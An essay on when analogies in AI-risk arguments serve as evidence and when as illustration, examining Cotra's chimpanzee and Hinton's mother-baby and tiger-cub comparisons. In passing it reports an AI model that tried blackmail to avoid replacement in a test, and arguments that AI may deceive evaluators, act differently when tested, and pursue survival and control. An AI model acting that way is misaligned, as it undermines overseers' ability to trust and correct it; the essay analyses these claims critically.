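# Analogies in arguments about AI: when an analogy's failure undermines a conclusion and when it is only an illustration

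## What an analogy is and what it can do in an argument

An analogy compares two things or systems to draw attention to ways in which they are alike. Analogies are common in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), partly because many of these arguments concern systems that nobody has built yet. Writers compare the training of AI systems with natural selection, the control of AI with the control of nuclear weapons, and a company's use of books as training data with a student's reading. Sometimes the comparison is the reason for the conclusion, so the conclusion loses support if the comparison fails. In other cases, the comparison only helps readers picture a claim that rests on separate reasons, so a flaw in the comparison doesn't weaken the claim.

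The same comparison can illustrate a conclusion or serve as the reason for it. Someone who says "AI could turn on its makers, as a hand-raised chimpanzee can" relies very little on the comparison. A single chimpanzee that grew up among people and later attacked one of them is enough to show that a friendly upbringing does not guarantee friendly behaviour, and a listener who finds apes a poor stand-in for software can ignore the example and think about AI directly. Someone who says "AI will probably turn on its makers, because hand-raised chimpanzees do" gives chimpanzees as the only reason. If chimpanzees attack out of drives that AI systems lack, or if most hand-raised chimpanzees never attack anyone, that speaker has given no grounds for expecting trouble from AI, though there may be other grounds.

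### The parts of an analogy

The familiar case a speaker draws on is the *source*, and the case the speaker wants to explain is the *target*. Here the source is the hand-raised chimpanzee and the target is some AI system. The *mapping* lists which parts of the source correspond to which parts of the target: chimpanzee to AI system, keeper to developer, hand-rearing to training, and attack to whatever the speaker fears the AI will do. The psychologists Gentner and Smith (2012), in *Analogical Reasoning*, report that people prefer to match each part of the source with only one part of the target. They add that the relations between the parts have to match, though the parts themselves may look nothing alike. The physical differences between a chimpanzee and software are therefore no objection to the analogy. But writing down the mapping shows that "turning on" a keeper is vague when applied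 to AI. A chimpanzee does it by biting, while an AI system might do it by lying in a report, sabotaging a piece of work or seizing control of a data centre.

In 1966, the British philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed setting the two cases side by side in a table. Her simplest example, reproduced in Bartha's *Analogy in the natural sciences* (2015), compares the Earth with the Moon to consider whether there might be humans on the Moon. Both bodies are spherical, a known similarity. Only the Earth has an atmosphere, a known difference. The Earth has humans, but Hesse put a question mark for the Moon because this feature of the source was not yet known to hold or fail in the target. She called these three groups the positive, negative and neutral analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) traces the terms "positive" and "negative" to the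 economist John Maynard Keynes in 1921.

A table of this kind for the chimpanzee might begin as follows.

| | Hand-raised chimpanzee | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Known similarity | People shaped its behaviour from early on | People shaped its behaviour in training |
| Known similarity | Keepers judge its motives largely by how it behaves | Developers judge its aims largely by how it behaves |
| Known difference | Inherited its drives from wild ancestors | Acquired its dispositions from data and training |
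| Not yet known to match | Some adults seriously harm the people who raised them | ? |

Someone who argues from the analogy proposes to replace the question mark. Whether the other rows justify this depends on the *relevant differences*, which are the differences between source and target that change whether the conclusion carries over. The Moon's lack of air is relevant to whether people live there, since people breathe, but not to whether the Moon casts a round shadow. Merely listing differences is therefore not yet an objection. Chimpanzees' fur is irrelevant, but the origin of their drives may well be relevant if those drives cause the attacks.

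### Why the conclusion does not follow by logic alone

The standard form of an analogical argument is short:

1. The source has features A and also has property P.
2. The target has features A.
3. So the target probably has P.

Philosophers call such arguments *ampliative* because their conclusions go beyond what their premises guarantee. Hesse's table contains a counterexample. Let A be "is spherical" and P be "has an atmosphere". The Earth has both properties, but the Moon is spherical and has no atmosphere. Adding "probably" to the conclusion does not fix the inference, because the premises describe one object in which A and P occur together and do not indicate whether A and P are related.

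If we add the missing premise that whatever has A also has P, the conclusion follows deductively. The argument then no longer needs the source, because the rule applies directly to the target, though the source may still be part of the evidence for the rule. John Stuart Mill made a similar point in *Fallacies Of Generalization*, a chapter of his *System of Logic* (1843). He wrote that once we have the slightest reason to suppose a real connection between the two properties, the argument is no longer one of analogy, because we are reasoning from a presumed law of causation. In his view, resemblance by itself increases the conclusion's probability only by an amount that is generally small and that nobody can quantify.

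Arguments by analogy vary greatly in strength. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a strong one, in which engineers predict the stresses in a planned structure by measuring water in a system of pipes, because the equations for the two problems have the same mathematical form. Its weak example is Thomas Reid's 1785 argument that other planets might have inhabitants. The planets orbit the sun as the Earth does, they turn on an axis and several have moons, so Reid thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that creatures live on them. His list of similarities is longer than many, and it includes light from the sun, which plainly matters to life on Earth. But as Mill remarked of the same inference, nobody knew whether such properties, even all of them together, are the conditions that having inhabitants depends on. A long list of similarities is therefore not enough to make an argument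 by analogy strong.

In these arguments, "plausible" can mean that a claim has some degree of probability, or only that it deserves investigation. Darwin was careful about this difference. In an 1860 letter, he wrote that the analogy with domestic breeding, along with what people knew of variation and the struggle for existence, made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree". He then proposed to see whether the hypothesis explained a large number of facts, which would provide most of the support for it. Likewise, an analogy can give us reason to investigate a hypothesis about AI without telling us how probable it is.

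### Five jobs for an analogy

The standard form covers only some of the ways people use analogies. In arguments about AI, a comparison usually serves one of five purposes, and what counts as failure depends on the purpose.

The simplest use of an analogy is to explain an idea. Gentner and Smith discuss a comparison by Sterman and colleagues at MIT between carbon dioxide in the atmosphere and water in a bathtub. Emissions are the tap, removal is the drain, and the level rises as long as more comes in than goes out. The comparison is an *illustration* because it helps people picture the claim about the atmosphere, while the support for that claim comes from elsewhere. Similarly, one could illustrate the training of a neural network by describing a walker in fog who keeps stepping in whichever direction slopes down most steeply. An illustration fails when it leaves the listener with a false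 belief about the target. The bathtub could mislead people this way because its level responds quickly to the tap, while the atmosphere takes decades to respond to a change in emissions.

An analogy can also show that something is possible. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so general intelligence on very little power is physically possible. A *possibility claim* like this needs only one genuine example. ICAR's *Example*, an entry in a French research laboratory's dictionary of argumentation, notes that an example cannot establish a law but is in theory sufficient to refute a generalisation, and "nothing can do this" is a generalisation. The argument fails if the source is not a genuine instance of the thing in dispute. The brain is not made of silicon chips, so someone can accept that it achieves intelligence at 20 watts and still doubt that chips could.

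People often estimate how likely an outcome is in a new case from how often it occurred in past cases. The set of past cases is the *reference class*, and the frequency of the outcome in that set is the *base rate*. Suppose an economist lists steam power, electricity and the computer, finds that each took decades to raise productivity noticeably, and concludes that AI will probably take decades as well. This argument fails if the list omits technologies that raised productivity sooner, or if AI differs from the listed technologies in a way that changes how likely a long delay is. The chimpanzee argument is weak as a base-rate argument because it rests on a few well-known attacks. Without the number of chimpanzees that people have raised by hand, we can't calculate how often such attacks occur, so the attacks don't justify the word "probably".

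Counting matters much less when the speaker claims to know why the source turned out as it did, because the argument then transfers a mechanism. For example, natural selection kept whatever traits led to more offspring, and it left humans with a taste for sugar and sex rather than a steady wish for descendants. Training keeps whatever internal workings score well, so an AI system may likewise end up with aims other than the score. One well-understood source can be enough here if there is a *shared mechanism*, a cause or structure that produced the result in the source and also operates in the target. The argument fails if that cause is absent from the target or if something else in the target cancels its effect. An analogy in physics clearly failed this way when some nineteenth-century physicists treated atoms as if they were tuning forks and searched the light that atoms emit for the frequency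 patterns of a vibrating body. The analogy guided research for years, but quantum theory then showed that atomic spectra have an entirely different explanation.

Analogies that show a possibility, supply a base rate or transfer a mechanism are *evidential*, meaning that the speaker offers them as reasons to think a conclusion is true or probable. An analogy can also be used in a *parity argument* about how we should act, in which the speaker says we should treat two cases alike because they do not differ in any way that matters. One such argument is that a company may train a model on a shelf of library books because a student may read and learn from the same books without buying a licence. A parity argument fails if a critic can name a difference that matters under the relevant moral or legal standard.

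Courts do this routinely, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a series of British cases. In *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932) the House of Lords found the manufacturer of a bottle of ginger beer liable to a consumer who fell ill because of a dead snail in it. The manufacturer owed reasonable care, in part because the consumer had no chance to examine the contents. A court later extended the principle to an engineering firm whose negligent repair caused a lift to collapse. But the principle did not protect a workman injured by a defective crane, since he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects. Lifts, cranes and ginger beer look little alike, and the relevant difference between the cases was the chance to inspect. Parity between two cases also does not settle how both should be treated. Somebody who accepts that students and AI companies are alike could, in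 principle, conclude that both should pay.

### Illustration and proof from Aristotle to Perelman

Writers on rhetoric have long discussed the difference between illustrating a claim and supporting it, although the ancient vocabulary does not separate the two. Aristotle used one word, "example", for arguments from actual past events and for cases that the speaker makes up, which he divided into illustrative parallels and fables. ICAR gives his instance of each kind. The argument from past events is that the Greeks should not let the Persian king take Egypt, because Darius and Xerxes each took Egypt before crossing the sea to attack them. The parallel is that a city should not choose its officials by lot, since no crew would choose a helmsman that way. The fable, meant for a people about to hand power to a protector, is about a horse that accepted a rider in order to get revenge on a stag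 and became the man's slave.

Darius and Xerxes form a reference class of two. That is too few to establish a law, as ICAR observes, but enough to suggest preparing for war. The horse never existed, so it can't be counted as a case. Aristotle also gave speakers advice that comes close to the modern distinction. He said that examples given before the main argument look like an induction, and the speaker needs many of them, while examples given after it work like witnesses, and one good one is enough.

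Mill was harsher, complaining in *Fallacies Of Generalization* that opposing analogies are extremely easy to produce and that Cicero and the Stoic Cato could have traded them forever. Gentner and Smith give a modern example. When a US judge ordered Microsoft in 2002 to ship a rival's software with Windows, one writer on the web asked whether a six-pack of Coke should include a can of Pepsi. Another replied that if Ford had a monopoly on cars, nobody would let it sell them with only Ford radios and tires. The dispute was about whether monopoly is the relevant difference, and neither comparison settles that. Mill held that a metaphor is "an assertion that an argument exists", not an argument itself, and that the disputants have to show that "the same law is really operating" in both cases.

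Mill thought a metaphor could be useful even when it proves nothing. People who defend education by saying that weeds spring up in uncultivated soil have not proved their case, but they have pointed the listener toward a proof. The seeds of worthless things are everywhere and grow almost anywhere, and Mill thought this was as true of minds as of fields. He contrasted this with Francis Bacon's remark that the river of time carries down to us only the lightest of the ancient writings, while the weightier ones sink. Lightness in water and lightness in a book share only a name, and Mill pointed out that replacing "lightness" with "buoyancy" turns the same image against Bacon.

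The theorists Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca distinguished examples from illustrations most explicitly, in a 1958 treatise that ICAR quotes. An example helps establish a rule, while an illustration strengthens "adherence to a known and accepted rule". An example must be beyond question, because the case for the rule weakens if the example is rejected, but an illustration can be open to doubt as long as it is vivid. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca treated analogy separately, because an analogy joins cases from different spheres while examples and illustrations fall under a single rule. But we can still ask whether an audience accepts the general claim before it hears a comparison between apes and software. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca also noticed that a single list can contain both examples and illustrations. Descartes, arguing that one maker does better than many, began with buildings,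 cities and constitutions, where his contemporaries would readily agree. He ended with the claim that one sensible man's reasoning comes nearer the truth than the learning in books, which they were unlikely to accept unless the earlier cases had already persuaded them of the rule.

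## Finding out whether the conclusion rests on the analogy

Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca's distinction depends on what an audience accepts before it hears the comparison, which readers usually can't observe. But they can remove the comparison from the argument and see how much support is left for the conclusion. This *removal test* has five steps.

1. Write down the exact conclusion without mentioning the source.
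2. Mark its strength: something *can* happen, *tends to* happen or *will* happen.
3. Delete the analogy and restate the argument.
4. List the premises that are left.
5. Ask whether somebody who doubted the conclusion would now have a reason to accept it.

If the premises that remain without the analogy support the conclusion as well as before, the analogy was an illustration. If no premises remain, the conclusion rested on the analogy alone. In many arguments, the remaining premises support a weaker conclusion than the one the speaker drew, and the stronger conclusion depends on the analogy.

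Writing down the conclusion can be hard, since people who use analogies often leave it unstated. "AI is like a tiger cub" might mean that AI systems will attack us, or that a system's behaviour today is a poor guide to how a more capable version will behave. These claims need different support, so a reader who can't tell which one the speaker meant should test both.

How much a single example can support a conclusion depends on how strong the conclusion is. Here are three versions of a claim about hand-raised animals.

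| Conclusion | Is one true attack enough to establish it? | Does one gentle golden retriever count against it? |
|---|---|---|
| A hand-raised animal can turn on people | Yes | No |
| Hand-raised animals tend to turn on people | No, it needs a count of cases or a known cause | Yes, but only as one case among many |
| Every hand-raised animal will turn on people | No | Yes, and one is enough |

The words "could" and "might" obscure this difference. "AI could turn on us" may mean only that nothing rules it out, or that the chance is large enough to plan for. A probability would make the meaning clear, but speakers seldom give one.

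Deleting the analogy means deleting its vocabulary too. Suppose a writer who distrusts analogies predicts that AI systems will be "born into our society" and grow up surrounded by people. The prediction makes no explicit comparison, but "born" and "grow up" suggest children, most of whom turn out fine. Without those words, the prediction is that companies will train AI systems on human data and sell them to many customers. That may still be reassuring, but the writer now has to explain why.

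The last step considers a doubter because people who already agree with a conclusion tend to find any premise sufficient. The remaining premises need to give the doubter a reason to accept the conclusion, not a proof. They can draw on past experience, since it would be unreasonable to forbid that in an argument about systems that don't exist yet. An engineer who expects bugs in a new program because large programs nearly always have them is relying on experience with other programs, and that premise remains when we remove a comparison to chimpanzees from the argument.

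### The lion cub and the chimpanzee

In May 2023 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, discussed the risks of AI on the podcast of the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours. When the host, Rob Wiblin, asked which analogies she thought worth highlighting, Cotra compared developing AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, a comparison she had heard on an art podcast. She said the animal may be cute, but it is alien to you, and however well you raise it, "it could just tear off your face when it's an adult". She mentioned stories of primatologists who had kept a chimpanzee at home for years until something frightened it and it killed the person who had been like its parent.

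Without the animals, her conclusion is roughly that an AI system which behaves well while people train it could still harm them later. The word "could" marks it as a claim about what can happen. Deleting the lion cub and the chimpanzee leaves several premises from elsewhere in the same interview:

- Developers do not write an AI system's behaviour line by line. A black-box search procedure produces the system, and nobody really understands the result.
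- The search deliberately favours systems that are creative, act on their own initiative and understand their situation.
- If developers reward outcomes alone, a system that tricks them into thinking it has made a billion dollars may be easier to produce than one that makes a billion dollars.
- A system that recognises a test might behave well during the test and badly afterwards.

These premises give a reason to doubt that developers must know what their systems will do just because they built them. None of the premises mentions an animal, so the chimpanzee only illustrates the claim that a well-behaved system could later do harm. Pointing out that software is not an animal doesn't weaken that claim.

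The same four premises give much less support to the stronger conclusion that AI systems will probably turn on the people who train them. They explain how developers could fail to notice bad motives, but not how often training produces such motives. A listener who came away from the interview thinking this outcome was probable may have been relying on the chimpanzee analogy.

Critics of Cotra's chimpanzee comparison have concentrated on this gap. They accept that the comparison conveys the logical possibility of misalignment, meaning that an AI system could have aims its developers did not intend, but they deny that it makes misalignment plausible. They argue that a golden retriever would have been an equally valid choice, since people also raise golden retrievers by hand, and the dogs are famously gentle. They suspect that speakers pick whichever animal evokes the feeling they want. On this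 view, analogies serve to explain a new concept, put a picture in someone's head, or supply an example in a reference class. Only the last use gives an analogy any value as an argument, and then the speaker should look for all the relevant cases, including those that weaken the argument.

The golden retriever is a good objection to the claim that something raised to be friendly will probably grow up dangerous, but not to the claim that it could. The chimpanzee shows that a friendly upbringing can fail, and even many gentle dogs don't show that it guarantees a friendly adult. Equally, the chimpanzee doesn't show that people can't raise something safe, since they have done so with dogs.

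One reply in Cotra's defence is that a listener would be unlikely to come away believing that AI simply is a chimpanzee, because the interview made many other comparisons. Wiblin had already compared predicting future AI to predicting octopuses from their sea-snail ancestors, and to awaiting aliens who had announced their visit but not their motives. After the chimpanzee, he brought up people who think of AI as a tool, like a toaster, and Cotra suggested Google Maps as a fairer version. They then discussed the economy and corporations. Cotra also said that analogies are "really leaky" and that the field badly needed empirical tests to tell the possibilities apart.

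But the reassuring comparisons were all to tools, and the speakers discussed them only briefly. Wiblin attributed the tool picture to a "shrinking number of people" who aren't worried, and Cotra answered that nobody designs AI systems the way programmers designed Google Maps. Neither mentioned an animal bred to be gentle, which would have been a harder case. The reply answers the charge that Cotra presented one frightening picture as the only one available, but it doesn't make the chimpanzee comparison stronger evidence of what is likely, because a varied list of comparisons isn't a sample that could be used to estimate a frequency.

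Other defenders say that the dog is the selectively chosen example, because humans have domesticated only a tiny minority of species, and each took a long time. The critics answer that developers select AI systems for good behaviour, which is more like breeding dogs than taking a wild ape home. Both sides are now arguing about frequencies and causes. That is the right argument for deciding whether something will probably happen, but Cotra claimed only that it could, which doesn't depend on settling that argument.

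### What one true example can establish

Most differences between an example and AI don't weaken an argument that uses the example only to show that something is possible. A single F that did G disproves "No F ever does G", whether or not that F resembles AI in any other way.

The argument can still fail if the example is not a real instance of what the speaker says it is, or if the general statement it refutes does not cover AI.

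To check whether the example is real, a reader has to find out what happened, though errors of detail may not matter. In the best-known case of this kind, in Connecticut in 2009, a chimpanzee named Travis, raised from infancy by his owner, mauled and blinded his owner's friend. The case differs from the story Cotra told, because the victim survived and had not raised him, but it is still a real instance of a hand-raised animal attacking someone it knew. A fable fails this check because its events never happened. In The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*, from June 2023, Hinton, a computer scientist, imagines a household robot much smarter than its owner and says the situation is "kind of like the sorcerer's apprentice". The story of the apprentice and his enchanted broom can illustrate the worry, but it can't show anyone who thinks the worry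 impossible that they are wrong.

A counterexample refutes a general statement only if it falls under that statement. Travis, a chimpanzee, refutes the statement that no creature raised with affection ever attacks people. But an optimist about AI may hold only a narrower view, that a system won't attack people if training created all of its dispositions and its developers can test and retrain it at will. Travis doesn't refute that view, because a chimpanzee inherits its drives from wild ancestors and nobody can retrain it in this way. A reader can check whether an example counts against a doubter's view by asking the doubter which general statement they rely on, and then seeing whether the example falls under it.

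The same questions apply when a writer cites natural selection as one real case of an optimising process that produced minds with their own aims.

Coverage stops being a problem when the example is itself an AI system. Egan's August 2025 CNN report, *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive*, describes an AI model that tried to blackmail an engineer over an affair to avoid being replaced. This happened in a fictional scenario that the developer had set up as a test, so it doesn't show how often models would do this in ordinary use. But it refutes the claim that a trained AI model never acts against the people in charge of it, so an argument that this is merely possible no longer needs the analogy with apes.

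### Hinton's mother and baby

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has used the same comparison for two nearly opposite purposes. In the Spectator interview, he asked for cases in which a less intelligent thing controls a more intelligent one, and could offer only a baby and its mother. He found little comfort in this example because a mother is "wired" so that she can't stand the baby crying, she cares about its welfare, and the gap in intelligence is smaller than the one he expects between people and AI. He made a similar point on BBC radio in December 2024, saying that evolution had put a lot of work into letting the baby control the mother and that this was about the only example he knew (Common Dreams, 2025).

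Hinton concludes in these interviews that people may not be able to control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and he concedes that the baby is an exception. The removal test gives an unusual result here, because deleting the baby example makes his case for worry slightly stronger.

By August 2025, Hinton had turned the exception into a proposal. In a speech at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas, he called a mother under the control of her baby "the right model" because it is "the only model we have" of the less intelligent controlling the more intelligent. He proposed that developers give AI systems something like maternal instincts, so that they would go on caring about people after they had become smarter than us (Rogelberg 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models with 'maternal instincts'*).

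Hinton's remark about the baby and its mother supports at least one modest conclusion, that a less intelligent being can control a more intelligent one. Whether the baby is a real counterexample to the claim that this never happens depends on what "control" means. A baby gets its mother out of bed at three in the morning, but she decides where they live and which doctor they see. The baby influences some of her decisions, which is a good deal less than being in charge. Hinton had applied a strict standard in 2023, when he ruled out the Covid virus as an example because it disrupts our lives without making decisions about what should happen. The baby is a better example than the virus, since its crying works through the mother's concern for what it needs. The baby example is sound if we replace "control" with "influence", but not if "control" means having the final say.

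In *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, Boran (2026) argues that the idea of a maternal instinct is itself shaky and fits poorly with the varied realities of pregnancy, birth and caregiving. The possibility claim can still hold if Boran is right, because parents do get up for crying babies, whether the cause is hormones, social pressure or a decision. Egan reports that Hinton himself mentioned social pressure as well as instinct. The objection is a bigger problem for the plan, because engineers who want to copy whatever makes mothers responsive have to know what it is.

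It is less certain that the possibility claim covers AI systems much smarter than people. In an interview quoted in *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, Hinton asked the journalist Alex Kantrowitz for examples of a "much smarter thing" under the control of a "much less smart thing", and Kantrowitz answered "Zero." Adding "much" may exclude mothers and babies from the general statement, at least if Hinton was right in 2023 that the gap between them is comparatively small. In that case, the baby example refutes only the broader statement without "much", and someone who expects AI systems to be vastly smarter than people can accept the example and remain pessimistic.

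Other critics have offered more examples. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, observed that political, business and military leaders often direct staff who are smarter than they are, according to Harrison Dupré, in *Meta’s Head of AI Has Some Interesting Beliefs About Dominance and Submission*. Two Guardian readers, Withers and Burt (2025), replied to Hinton's radio interview in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence has a surprising blindspot*. Withers argued that people control their surroundings much less than they suppose, and Burt brought up slavery and political oppression. Every genuine case of cleverer people taking orders supports the modest conclusion that this can happen. But the extra cases cast doubt on the word "only", and Hinton's stronger conclusions depend on it.

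At the same conference Hinton called AI that cares for us like a mother "the only good outcome" and added, "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me." But one known example of something doesn't show that there is only one way to achieve it. Before 1903 the only known models of heavier-than-air powered flight were birds, bats and insects, which all flap their wings, but airplanes do not. Egan reports that Emmett Shear, who runs the AI alignment company Softmax, said at Ai4 that people should build collaborative relationships with AI. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li called Hinton's framing wrong and said that nobody should have to give up their dignity. Shear's suggestion challenges the claim that Hinton's outcome is the only good one, and Li doubts that it would be good, but both can accept that babies influence their mothers.

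Much of Hinton's plan remains if we remove the comparison to a mother and baby. He argues that a capable AI system will develop the subgoals of staying alive and gaining control, because both help with almost any other goal. He thinks efforts to keep such a system submissive will fail because it will be smart enough to get around them. The remaining option is to make it care what happens to people. He also argues that the caring would last, since most such systems won't want to remove it "because they don't want us to die". This argument could persuade a doubter who had never heard the analogy, because it relies only on the general point that a system with a goal can foresee that dropping the goal would make it less likely to be achieved.

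The example of the mother did give some assurance that such caring is achievable, and that assurance is hard to replace. Hinton said at Ai4 that it wasn't clear to him how to achieve it technically. Evolution produced it in mammals, which shows it is possible in brains shaped by evolution. Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, has since tried something similar in software. In a small simulated world, people get thirsty, and a neural network can bring them water or continue a task that earns it a reward. A second network, the "mother", corrects the first during training and is then removed. The trained network keeps a learned measure of how acceptable each action is for the people affected, and a veto blocks actions that score too low. In one experiment, networks with these protections caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes.

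The family vocabulary in Balogh's paper is illustration, because his theorems and experiments would stand if we renamed his "mother" a supervisor. His results also cover less than Hinton hopes for. They hold in a finite world under stated conditions, with the veto protected from change. Balogh has no general result on whether the network would choose to keep the mechanism if it could remove it, as Hinton expects his AI mothers to do.

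### From "can" to "will", and back to "only an illustration"

Hinton moved from "the only model we have" to "the only good outcome" within a few sentences, but a claim can also get stronger as other people repeat it. Hinton has often compared AI to a cute tiger cub, and his wording is careful. As Rogelberg reports, he said that the owner should worry unless there is strong assurance that the cub won't be a killer when it grows up. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who says the tiger is safe, and doesn't predict an attack. *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (October 2026), a news agency report in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, opens with the question of whether AI is like a tiger cub at home that will end up devouring us when it grows up, which makes the attack part of the comparison.

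A shift from "can" to a stronger claim is easy to miss because the example stays the same. A reader confirms that chimpanzees have attacked people and feels that the argument holds. But that fact supports only the claim with "can", and a stronger claim needs its own premise. One way to catch the shift is to write down how strong the conclusion is each time it appears and look for new evidence wherever it gets stronger.

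A speaker can also openly weaken a claim. Balogh quotes Hinton in November 2025 as saying of the plan to make AI care about us, "There may be other ways to do it". Hinton said it was the only way he could see at present. This is a weaker claim than "the only good outcome", and the mother-and-baby analogy can support it because it covers only the ways Hinton knows of and allows that there may be others.

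A less satisfactory response to criticism of an analogy is to call it an illustration while keeping the conclusion just as strong. Suppose a columnist writes, "AI will turn on us. We have all seen what happens when people raise chimpanzees." A critic replies that apes have drives which AI systems may lack, and the columnist answers that the chimpanzee was only an illustration. If the column gave no other reason, removing the analogy leaves only an assertion, so the columnist's answer concedes that the column offered no argument. New reasons given in the reply may be good, but they don't change what the original column rested on.

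Readers can usually tell from the text whether the columnist's conclusion rests on the analogy. They can't inspect the columnist's intentions, which the columnist may not remember accurately either. Connecting words are a good place to start. "Because", "so" and "that is why" offer the comparison as a reason, while "imagine" and "picture" usually don't. Fortune reported that Hinton introduced the tiger cub as "the best way to understand it emotionally", which clearly labels it as an illustration. But he called the mother and baby the right model because, he said, it was the only one.

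Labels can mislead, however, so it is better to check whether the text gives reasons besides the analogy that are strong enough to support its conclusion. Hinton's tiger cub analogy also passes this check. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports Hinton's argument that AI systems "may derive subgoals" that make them want to get rid of people, even if no bad actor is involved. A critic who wants to dispute this has to show that such subgoals wouldn't arise or that developers could keep them in check, and how few tigers make good pets is irrelevant to both questions.

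An author's response to an attack on the mapping also helps show whether the conclusion rests on the analogy. Authors who meant only to illustrate a point can drop the comparison and carry on, or use a different one. Those who defend it point by point, or argue that it is better than a rival comparison, are treating it as evidence.

Cotra used analogies both to illustrate and to argue. She offered the chimpanzee as one mental picture among several, and her claim that AI could do harm doesn't depend on it. But when Google Maps came up, she said that AI development was much more like breeding or raising an animal, and cited the black-box search as her reason. She was then claiming that the two processes are similar and inviting her listeners to expect similar surprises. A critic can fairly ask whether the similarity justifies that expectation, even though the chimpanzee began as an illustration.

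## Testing whether a similarity supports a prediction

AI development may well be more like raising an animal than like designing Google Maps, as Cotra said. But two processes can be alike in many ways and still have different results, so a listener needs a way to tell whether a particular similarity is a reason to expect the same outcome.

### Why counting similarities fails

The obvious method is to count similarities, which textbooks commonly say strengthen an analogy, and differences, which they say weaken it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mill at one point reasoned that if two things we know well agree in nine out of ten properties, the probability that they share any further property is 0.9. In 1956 the economist Roy Harrod treated known properties like balls drawn blindly from an urn. If most of the balls so far are white, most of the remaining ones probably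 are too.

Properties are harder to count than balls drawn from an urn. Someone arguing that AI resembles a chimpanzee can list "people trained it", "people rewarded it" and "people corrected it" as three similarities, and a critic can insist that they are one. The listed properties also aren't a random sample, because advocates of an analogy pick out similarities and its critics pick out differences.

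Even an honest count of similarities would include some that have no bearing on the conclusion. The philosopher Peter Achinstein noticed that "has the same colour as" among swans shares logical properties with "has the same length as" among line segments. Every swan matches itself in colour, if one swan matches another then the second matches the first, and two swans that match a third match each other. The same is true of line segments and length. Swans of the same colour commonly gather in groups, but it would be absurd to infer that line segments of the same length do too.

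A long list of similarities can sometimes support a prediction. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including the colour of its light, its crooked path, its power to melt metals and its sulphurous smell. Pointed metal rods attracted the laboratory fluid, so he predicted that they would attract lightning too. He knew of no cause that connected the twelve properties with attraction to points. But lightning and the laboratory fluid had agreed in every way he could compare them, which is what we would expect if they were the same thing. Franklin didn't treat the list as proof, and ended it with "Let the experiment be made."

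### Gentner, Bartha and Norton on what makes an analogy strong

Dedre Gentner proposed in 1983 that a good analogy matches a connected system of relations. Electricity in a wire and water in a pipe have little in common on the surface, but they follow laws of the same form. The voltage difference along a wire equals the current times the resistance, and the pressure difference along a pipe equals the rate of flow times a constant. Someone who knows that doubling the pressure difference doubles the flow can therefore work out that doubling the voltage doubles the current. The wetness of water plays no part in the law, so the analogy gives no reason to expect a wire to be wet.

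*Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) reports that people prefer connected systems of relations when they compare two cases side by side. They are much worse at thinking of such cases in the first place. In a 2015 experiment, Trench and Minervino asked participants to argue for something by analogy, in situations that paralleled the plots of popular films they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70% used the film, compared with 30% when only the underlying relations matched. So when we look for a comparison for a machine that talks, we are likely to think first of something else that talks, whether or not it works in a similar way.

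Gentner and her colleagues built a computer program that scored analogies by how well their connected relations matched. The original version used only structure, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case where that gives the wrong answer. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, so perhaps simple organisms could live on Mars. Present-day Mars is freezing, like Antarctica, while Mars 3.5 billion years ago was probably warmer. Present-day Mars would score higher because its structure matches more closely, but ancient Mars is the better place to expect life because cold makes life harder. To rank the two correctly, we have to know whether each condition helps or hinders the result.

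Gentner includes a later stage in which people check that an inference fits the mapping and doesn't contradict known facts about the target. That would catch plainly false predictions, but neither check shows that a warmer Mars is a better prospect.

The philosopher Paul Bartha starts from the source alone. In a 2010 book he set two requirements. First, there must be a clear connection in the source between the known features and the property we want to predict. Second, there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no known difference in anything the connection depends on. (Bartha also wrote the encyclopedia's entry on analogy, so its criticisms of other theories come from a rival.)

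In one of Bartha's examples, the square has the largest area among rectangles with a given perimeter, which suggests that the cube has the largest volume among boxes with a given surface area. To test this prediction, Bartha advises checking what a proof of the first result uses. For a rectangle with sides *a* and *b*, one proof uses the fact that √(*ab*) is never more than (*a* + *b*)/2, and equals it only when *a* = *b*. The perimeter fixes *a* + *b*, so the area *ab* is largest for a square. The same fact about averages holds for three numbers. For a box with sides *a*, *b* and *c*, the cube root of (*ab*)(*bc*)(*ca*) is never more than (*ab* + *bc* + *ca*)/3, and equals it only when all three sides are equal. The surface area fixes the right-hand side, and the product on the left is the square of the volume, so the volume is largest for a cube.

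Another proof for rectangles uses the identity *ab* = ((*a* + *b*)² − (*a* − *b*)²)/4. It is just as valid, but it is about two numbers and has no equally direct version for three. Boxes and rectangles are equally similar whichever proof we use, but the proofs link the features to the result in different ways, and only one of those links extends easily to boxes.

John Norton, a philosopher of science, thinks that facts about the subject, rather than a general form of argument, support an inference from analogy. He thinks attempts to write down such a form always leave some of the judgement to intuition. When Galileo pointed his telescope at the Moon in 1610, he saw points of light just ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. On Earth, the rising sun lights mountaintops before it reaches the ground around them, so he concluded that the Moon has mountains, and he estimated their height. For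 Norton, the inference is good because light and shadow behave the same way on the Earth and the Moon, and formal similarity would not have supported it without that fact.

Norton's theory is hard to use when nobody knows the relevant fact. Sometimes people draw an analogy to discover that fact, as physicists did when they compared atoms with tuning forks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that his theory gives no useful criteria for most analogical arguments.

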